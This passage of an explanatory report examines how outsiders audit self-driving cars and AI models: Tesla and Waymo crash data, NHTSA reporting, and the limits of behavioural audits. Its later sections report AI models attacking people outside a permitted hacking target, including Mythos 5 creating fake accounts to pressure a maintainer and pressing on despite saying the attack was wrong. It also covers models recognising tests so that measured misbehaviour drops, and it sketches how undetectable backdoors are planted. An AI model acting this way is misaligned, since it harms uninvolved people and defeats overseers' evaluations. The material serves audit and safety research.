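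Tesla also revised its rates for manual driving. It had originally published one rate for driving with active safety features and another for driving without them, and the revision combined the two. A combined rate should lie between the rates that go into it, but in 8 of the 11 quarters that Goodall could check, it was higher than both.

In the first quarter of 2020, Teslas crashed 44.1 times per 100 million miles with active safety features and 64.1 times without, and the combined rate, 61.3, did lie between the two. For the combined rate to be so close to the higher one, Teslas would have had to travel about 6.3 times as far without the features as with them. Goodall considers this highly unlikely, because automatic emergency braking turns on at the start of every drive.

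Tesla's later dashboard makes the ratio look even less likely. In 2025, Teslas with active safety features covered more than 150 times as many manual miles as Teslas without them. Older cars made up more of the fleet in 2020, and Tesla may have defined the categories differently then, but these differences are hardly enough to reverse the proportions.

The revision made Autopilot look much safer compared with manual driving. The original figures for the first quarter of 2021 were 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 for manual driving with active safety features, so the Autopilot rate was about half the manual rate. The revised figures were 21.6 with Autopilot and 101.6 without, which made the Autopilot rate about a fifth of the manual rate.

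Goodall could not determine whether Tesla had left out crashes or classified them unusually. He discloses that he has been a paid expert witness for people suing Tesla, but anyone can repeat his calculations because they use only published rates. Auditors who rely on company figures should save a copy of each release, because a comparison over several years can otherwise include changes in how the company compiled them.

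### Waymo's figures

Waymo's results are easier to interpret, partly because its cars have no driver who can switch the system off in difficult traffic. According to the Reuters investigation, Waymo compares its cars with human-driven ones in the same cities, adjusts for the types of roads and neighborhoods, and counts the same kind of crash for both. It also publishes studies with outside researchers in peer-reviewed journals.

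Outsiders can recalculate much of Waymo's record, as Jang did, by combining NHTSA's crash reports with the mileage the company publishes by location. Tesla's dashboard provides totals, but outsiders cannot match them to individual crashes. Even with Waymo, they have to trust the company's count of miles.

Waymo had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, against 58 expected from the human benchmark. That benchmark would have to be more than six times too high to explain the difference, even allowing for chance in such a small count. The gap is smaller for less severe crashes. In November 2025, Koopman cited Waymo's figure of 79% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, a factor of 4.8.

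Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. In 2024, Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re studied liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be as low as 72%. Waymo took part in the study and has updated its cars' software many times since.

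The human benchmarks remain uncertain, especially for minor crashes. Tesla's website cites NHTSA estimates that people don't report 60% of property-damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. Companies running driverless cars have to report far more of theirs. Researchers can adjust the human figures for unreported crashes, but the result then depends on an estimate of how many there were. Serious crashes are less likely to go unreported, so the comparison of 3 with 58 is more reliable than one based on minor crashes.

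Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison, since at the national rate human driving would have led to only about three over Waymo's 271 million miles. Crash rates also leave out other kinds of harm, such as passing stopped school buses or obstructing emergency services. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cites a news report that five Waymo cars blocked first responders during a shooting.

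Waymo's record is therefore good evidence that its service has caused fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have. The record is little help in judging whether the latest software is safer than the previous version, because Waymo does not publish mileage by version.

### What mandatory reports leave out

Companies have less control over what they report to regulators. Under NHTSA's rule, they must report a crash involving driver assistance if the system was on within the 30 seconds before it and the crash led to a death, a trip to the hospital or an airbag deployment, among other triggers, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*.

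Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote in the June 2026 letter that companies may keep some fields confidential, including the software version, but that Tesla is the only one that regularly does so. They asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, fleet size and road type, and to explain why it accepts Tesla's redactions.

The redactions make it hard to learn much even from fatal crashes. Tesla confirmed in a report to NHTSA that driver assistance was engaged when one of its cars crossed a highway median and killed a man, but it redacted the details, according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026). A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths from the same records. Without the software version, readers can't use these crashes to compare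 one release with another.

A system can also be engaged during a crash that its software did not cause. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman, its driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Federal investigators found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Condon, 2026, *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*). A bystander's video would not have shown this.

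Late reports can create a false trend. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit of Tesla because the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Suppose a fifth of crashes reach the database six months late. An auditor who compares the latest half year with the one before will see 20% fewer crashes even if the true number hasn't changed. Waiting for the late reports avoids this, but by then the software may be out of date.

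The rule also changed in June 2025, and Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the amended version dropped some previously required reporting. A fall in crash reports after that date could partly reflect the new rule. In May 2026, NHTSA applied to continue collecting the reports for another three years.

California's disengagement reports never covered FSD, because they excluded systems below Level 3. They also excluded commercial driverless services, so they did not show how Waymo's cars performed with paying passengers. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) lists more than 9 million test miles in total for the year to November 2025 and states that the reports are not suited to comparing companies.

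As a replacement, the department proposed collecting mileage from testing and commercial service, along with police notices of traffic violations. During tests, companies would also report any braking on faster roads that exceeded 5 meters per second squared, about half the acceleration due to gravity. Measuring hard braking depends less on a test driver's judgment than counting disengagements does. But if a car failed to brake for an obstacle, the failure would not be reported unless the car crashed or broke a rule.

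### From owners' complaints to federal investigations

NHTSA can demand the internal data that outsiders lack, and public complaints often prompt it to do so. The table lists investigations of Tesla's systems that began because of public evidence or crash reports.

| Alleged problem | What prompted NHTSA | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden braking with nothing ahead | A rise in owners' complaints from November 2021 | Closed in June 2026 |
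| FSD crashes in glare, fog or dust | Four mandatory crash reports | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| FSD running red lights or entering oncoming lanes | 44 complaints and 14 crash or media reports | Still open in May 2026 |
| Crashes while owners moved cars by phone app | Reports of several crashes | Closed in April 2026 |
| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | A petition with three links to videos | Petition under review since October 2026 |

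In the braking investigation, NHTSA received 1,182 reports, while Tesla supplied 25,731 (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026). An auditor with only the public complaints would have seen less than 5% of the known incidents. NHTSA also found that complaints rose around events such as a recall, news stories and the opening of its own investigation.

Tesla released software updates in early 2022 to reduce the braking. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The investigation covered a fixed group of 695,000 cars, so changing sales cannot explain the fall. The updates may have worked, but owners may also have become used to the braking or stopped reporting it. NHTSA closed the case because it had found no collisions and considered the danger low. It said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

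The red-light investigation shows that a few complaints can quickly lead to much more evidence. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists several incidents at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there, so later drives through that junction, like drives on the routes in popular videos, would reveal little about how FSD performs elsewhere.

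NHTSA then asked Tesla for the company's records. By January 2026 the agency had 62 complaints, while Tesla still had 8,313 records to review (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla had found these records with keyword searches, which it said produced many irrelevant results, according to Stocktwits' *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe*, so 8,313 is not a count of violations. NHTSA extended the deadline to February and later gave Tesla until April 13 for part of its answer.

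Even the company's records can be incomplete. During NHTSA's investigation of crashes in poor visibility, Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labeling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that this could have led to under-reporting.

The same investigation also included a more direct test of an update than crash totals can provide. Tesla had improved the software that detects when glare or dust is impairing the cameras, and it estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes NHTSA had identified. This estimate depends on replaying or reconstructing what each car's cameras captured, which outsiders cannot do. NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, so it could not compare crash rates before and after.

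In March 2026, NHTSA moved its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). Electrek reported that the agency was also examining six more crashes that might be related.

### Why crash rates and disengagement rates can both be right

Tesla averaged one major collision per 5 million FSD miles in the first ten months of 2025. On the owner-run tracker, version 13.2 averaged one critical disengagement every 444 miles. Both figures could be accurate, because the driver prevents most of the system's errors from becoming crashes.

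Let *E* be the number of errors per mile that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in, and *c* the share that drivers catch. If drivers take over only for such errors, and nothing else causes a crash:

critical disengagements per mile = *E* × *c*

crashes per mile = *E* × (1 − *c*)

A system can make many errors and still have a low crash rate if *c* is close to 1. Real drivers also take over when no crash would have followed, so the tracker's figure overstates *E* × *c*. By these figures, there were about 11,000 critical disengagements for every major collision.

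Tesla argues that the car and its driver should be judged together, and that judging FSD only by how it maneuvers would be a "fundamental mischaracterization of its safety design." This is reasonable for measuring whether owners who supervise FSD crash less often, but crash figures for supervised driving cannot show that it would be safe to stop supervising. Musk nevertheless told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla might soon let drivers text, depending on its safety statistics.

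Together, the two figures give a rough idea of what unsupervised driving would require. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features have a major collision about every 2 million miles. If FSD needs a critical disengagement every 444 miles, it could match that rate unsupervised only if at most about one in 4,400 of those disengagements prevented a major collision. If one in 100 did, an unsupervised car would have a major collision about every 44,000 miles.

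An auditor can also use the two measures together to test whether FSD has improved. If drivers merely became less careful, they would take over less often but crash more. If takeovers and crashes both become rarer, *E* must have fallen, at least in this simple model.

Away from highways, Tesla's dashboard and the tracker show roughly the same improvement. The dashboard shows 77 major collisions in 134 million FSD miles between January and October 2024, and 240 in 706 million miles in the same months of 2025. The rate fell by 41%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 54%. The collision rate for manually driven Teslas changed little, so milder weather or safer roads probably don't explain the drop. On the tracker, critical disengagements per mile in cities fell by about half between versions 12.5 and 13.2, which Tesla released toward the end of 2024.

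This is better evidence of improvement than either source alone, but it does not isolate the software's effect. FSD mileage grew about 4.5 times between the two years, so many of the drivers were new, and perhaps the streets they used it on were too. The dashboard also does not separate collisions by software version.

On highways, the two sources conflict. The tracker's figures implied that critical disengagements had become at least seven times rarer with version 13.2, but Tesla's rate of major collisions rose by 17%. The interval runs from a fall of 21% to a rise of 75%, so the rate may not have changed, but it did not fall sevenfold. Drivers may have paid less attention as takeovers became rarer, or other vehicles may cause most of the remaining crashes. The tracker's figures may also overstate the improvement.

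More recent crash counts are hard to interpret without mileage. Motorhead reports 950 Tesla crashes involving driver assistance and an airbag deployment in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, and argues that crashes grew faster than miles. But the share of FSD miles driven off highways also rose, from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report, and that shift alone could raise the overall crash rate. To check this, an auditor would need the 2026 mileage for each type of road and crash counts that use the same definition in both years.

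## What behavior cannot reveal even when every record is available

Suppose Tesla published the mileage for each version of its software, every owner uploaded every drive, and there were enough crashes to make chance unimportant. An outside auditor could then calculate accurate crash rates for each version. But the auditor still wouldn't know how the cars would behave in conditions they had never driven in, whether they behaved differently during tests, or why they made mistakes.

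### Conditions that nobody has tried

Any record of behavior fits many different systems. Describing each traffic situation by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining and whether a pedestrian is near, gives 1,048,576 possible combinations. If a car has made the right decision about braking in a million of them, its record fits both a system that would handle the remaining 48,576 correctly and one that would get them all wrong.

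Many different systems could have produced the same record of behavior, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. In practice, people rule out most of these systems by assuming that a system behaves similarly in similar situations. If a car has braked for thousands of pedestrians in blue coats, it will probably brake for one in an orange coat. But this is an assumption about how the system works inside, and AI systems sometimes violate it. Casper and colleagues point out that very subtle features of an input can make AI systems fail unexpectedly. They also note that without such assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system.

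Random sampling requires a different assumption, that future use will resemble past use. If 3,000 randomly chosen trips contain no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 trips, however the car works inside. This limit applies to the average over all trips, so the car could still fail on every trip through wildfire smoke if such trips were rare enough. The limit would then no longer hold in a summer with many fires.

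### Triggers that no query will find

A developer could also plant a failure on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that whoever trains a model can hide a trigger that outsiders have no practical way of finding with queries. In the paper's example, a bank hires a firm to train software that decides on loan applications. The firm secretly adds a way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, and sells this service to applicants.

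The method uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The firm adds a step to the model that checks whether certain digits in the application form a valid signature for the rest of it. If they do, the model gives the decision the firm wants, and otherwise it decides as it normally would.

To set off the trigger, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. Even if the bank could also query an honest copy of the model, it could not find any application on which the two differ. Seeing applications that set off the trigger would not help it create another, because each signature works for only one application.

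Ordinary measurements are still useful despite the proof. It implies that applications containing the trigger almost never occur by accident, so the altered model is about as accurate as the unaltered one in normal use. An auditor's failure rate for ordinary applications would still be right, but the auditor could not claim that nobody can make the system misbehave. The proof concerns what a dishonest developer could do and is no evidence that any company has done it.

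Inspecting the model may not be enough either. Goldwasser and colleagues hid a trigger in models trained with two simple learning methods by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test could detect the trigger, even with the complete model and its training data. They did not prove this for the far more complicated training of today's chatbots. They suggest adding random noise to every input as one defense, since noise can disrupt a trigger. But the defender has to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input, and a developer who expects the noise can design around it.

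### How Volkswagen's cars recognized a test

A system can also behave well during tests and badly otherwise. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, when regulators ran them on rollers in a laboratory. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements they took with portable equipment in three diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, from a different manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit.

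Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software. California's regulators tested updated cars and found their emissions were still too high. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models, the company admitted that its software detected laboratory tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned the emission controls fully on only during the test.

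The laboratory test would have produced good results however many times it was repeated. The researchers exposed the problem by measuring the same gases on the road, but they could not tell from those measurements whether the cause was a faulty part or deliberate cheating. Finding out took pressure from regulators who could keep the company's cars off the market.

### Chatbots and agents that recognize tests

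A language model may behave differently in tests even if no developer intended it to, because test questions often look artificial and models can detect this. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Needham and others in which leading models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, though less well than people did. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using a model's internal activity. In all six models studied, the classifier scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

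A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that recognizing a test and changing behavior can diverge substantially. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which only 5 of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than one percentage point between conditions. It also cites a finding that models' statements about being tested have little effect on their behavior. Even so, one outside evaluator declined to assess a model because it appeared to recognize the tests, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

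The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, faced this problem when it investigated an incident in one of its own tests. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. The model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs.

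In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how common such behavior is by putting eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target, and the researchers recorded whether the model attacked anyone else. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another newer Claude model, never did.

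These results suggest that the newer models are much safer, but the newer models' written reasoning also mentioned more often that their conduct might be being tested. Mythos 5's reasoning raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, while that of newer Claude models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better-behaved models.

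A simple equation shows how recognition can distort a change claim. Let *s* be the share of test runs in which a model recognizes the test, *u* its rate of misbehavior when it does not, and *v* its rate when it does:

measured rate = (1 − *s*) × *u* + *s* × *v*

Suppose an old model and a new one both misbehave 10% of the time, except when they recognize that they are being tested, when they never misbehave. If the old model recognizes 10% of tests and the new one recognizes 60%, the misbehavior rate measured in tests falls from 9% to 4%. An auditor would report that misbehavior had fallen by more than half, even though the rate for users would still be 10%.

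If both models attacked equally often when they did not recognize the test, and never when they did, Mythos 5.1 would have had to recognize it in about 99.5% of runs to explain the whole difference from Mythos 5. Some real improvement therefore seems likely, but nobody can tell from these results how much. A smaller drop would be harder to interpret, because recognition in about half the runs would be enough to cut the measured attack rate from 60% to 30%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or test recognition explains the better behavior.

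A model can recognize a test without writing about it, so counting only the runs in which it doesn't mention a test would not exclude every run in which it recognized one. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 what the exercise was for, it said in 45% of its answers that the exercise was at least partly a test of its conduct. It had raised the idea unprompted in 2% of runs.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may misbehave because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in 32% of the institute's runs, but in 89% it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have behaved better with real people at risk. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such misbehavior seriously. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking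 as simulated when they were real.

What a model says it would do can differ from what it does. The researchers replayed the July incident with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. When asked, Mythos 5 usually said after about four pieces that an attack would cause harm and was not allowed. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. An auditor who only asked it questions would have wrongly concluded that about four pieces were usually enough to stop it.

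### Why ordinary use is partly protected

Records of ordinary use avoid much of this problem because there is no test for the system to recognize. If a system behaves well only in tests, its failures will appear in these records, so an auditor can compare them with test results, as the West Virginia researchers did with emissions.

Comparing a system's behavior in tests and in real use requires similar inputs. If a chatbot gives wrong doses in 1% of test conversations and 5% of those donated by users, the gap may arise because real users ask harder questions. The auditor could check this by testing the same version of the chatbot on the donated questions. If it still did much better than it had with the donors, test recognition would be one plausible reason, though the donors' accounts or settings might also have affected the answers.

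The protection is only partial because, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, some models' outputs describe real use as a simulation. A company can also give special treatment to people it knows are watching, as Tesla allegedly did for routes shown in popular Full Self-Driving videos. Auditors are therefore better protected when they use records from people the company has no reason to single out.

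### One act, several possible causes

A complete record of ordinary use would show what a system did, but often not why. In January 2026, a Waymo car passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, although the bus video looked like a software fault. Claude Code got worse because Anthropic changed the product around the model. A chatbot may also give dangerous advice because a user spent an hour persuading it to.

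The cause of a problem determines what would fix it and whether it is likely to return, but behavior alone may not reveal the cause. Around 2017, for example, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when ranking posts in its news feed, as Cen and Alur recount. This unintentionally promoted emotional content, and Facebook's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider could have recorded every post in thousands of feeds and still not known whether so many were angry because of Facebook's formula or because of what people liked to read.

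Asking a language model to explain its behavior does not reliably reveal the cause, because its explanations are often unfaithful to how it reached its answer, according to Casper and colleagues. Even much better access may leave the cause uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues could read Mythos 5's full written reasoning and change what it knew about its situation. They found that its mistaken arguments always favored continuing the attack, and suspected that its training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly. But they call their evidence for this suspicion indirect, because they lacked information about the training.

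### How much access an audit needs

Researchers disagree about how far auditors need to look inside a system. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur call it the necessary minimum but agree that it is not always enough. For example, it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice.

Cen and Alur call the ability to query the finished system the minimum access for an audit, because other kinds of access can leave an auditor guessing about how that system behaves. Two models trained on the same data, or by the same procedure, may behave very differently. Querying provides direct evidence of what the system does. It also costs less than inspecting the internals and exposes fewer trade secrets, and an auditor can reuse the same questions after the company redesigns the model.

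The main disagreement is about how much more access auditors should normally get. Cen and Alur would start with a specific requirement and ask only for the evidence needed to test it. New York City's law on hiring software, for instance, concerns how often the software selects people from different groups. They doubt that an auditor with a realistic set of applicants needs more than black-box access to measure this. They think full access to the development process is often unnecessary.

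Casper and colleagues are more concerned with failures that nobody has thought to specify. An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which small changes to an input push a model toward failure, which is much more efficient than guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability the developer tried to remove returns. Access to the internals could sometimes even provide evidence that a failure will not occur. For example, if nothing in a model's internal activity distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, the model could hardly be flattering each group's political views. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are still imperfect.

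Whether queries are enough depends on the claim being audited. An auditor can use Cen and Alur's approach to learn much about whether one version fails less often than another on common requests. But queries cannot establish that a system has no dangerous hidden behavior, and the work on undetectable triggers suggests that even access to the weights might not be enough.

Evidence on test recognition shows that AI systems can behave differently in tests than in deployment. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. They are contrasting AI with human recruiters, who could lie about whom they would hire. Their own list of open problems includes ensuring that audit results reflect the deployed system.

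Neither queries nor weights reveal exposure, such as how many miles a car drove or what people asked a chatbot.

### The least that companies could disclose

Four disclosures would repair most outside audits of ordinary use, and none of them requires a company to reveal its weights.

| Disclosure | What it would allow | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure for each version, by place and type of use | Calculating rates and comparing versions under similar conditions | Competitors learn how fast the business is growing |
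| A dated history of versions | Matching each record to the system that produced it | It may reveal product plans or details of safeguards |
| Exact definitions of the events that a company counts | Comparing figures from different periods and companies | Little, apart from keeping old definitions available |
| A random sample of logs | Estimating how often common failures occur without selection bias | Users' privacy and the work of protecting it |

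The version history would have to cover more than the model. An auditor of Claude Code would have needed the dates of changes to its default settings and instructions, and an auditor of Waymo would need to know when the company changed its procedures for remote assistants. Companies could delay publication by a few weeks to protect their plans, though auditors would then learn of a harmful update later.

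An auditor would not need an enormous sample of logs. If a chatbot fails in 1% of conversations, 5,000 random conversations from each of two versions would be enough to detect that the newer one fails half as often. The same number of random drives by self-driving cars would reveal almost nothing about serious crashes, because they are far too rare. For those, an auditor needs a complete list of crashes and a record of how much the cars were driven.

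The company could fix a numbered list of all its logs and let a public lottery draw decide which ones auditors see. It should not choose the sample itself, since that would bring back selection bias. The lottery works only if the list is complete, and even a company that wants to find its failures can overlook records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed some relevant transcripts. Anthropic came across these while gathering material to share with METR, an independent evaluation organization, and found a fourth incident in them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

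Privacy is the hardest problem, because removing names from a conversation does not always hide who wrote it. Casper and colleagues describe a method in which auditors develop tests on mock data and the company then runs them on the real data. This method would suit logs well, and auditors could receive only the resulting counts. However, they would have to trust the company to run the tests honestly and could not read surprising cases themselves.

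Alternatively, auditors could read the logs at the company's offices under confidentiality agreements. This could be expensive. Casper and colleagues compare it to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts. The investigation of Mythos 5 did something similar on a smaller scale. A few researchers from the institute and Anthropic could read the original transcripts, while a larger group saw copies with sensitive information removed.

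The US senators' requests to NHTSA and California's proposed reporting rules would add mileage figures, but neither would give outsiders a random sample of ordinary drives.

*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) points out that the EU's AI Act does not give researchers or civil society groups access to data. The paper calls for amendments that would provide access to data and models, at least for systems that the act classes as high-risk. It also calls for non-profits and investigative journalists to get data from large platforms under the Digital Services Act. Wider access would make it harder for companies to influence a small group of approved auditors, but more people would handle private data.

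Whether companies volunteer such information depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur point out that if the law presumes a system compliant until an auditor shows otherwise, a company has little reason to disclose anything. If the company has to show that its system complies, it gains by providing evidence. But that rule would also be hard on safe systems that have seen little use, such as a new driverless car with too few miles to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers.
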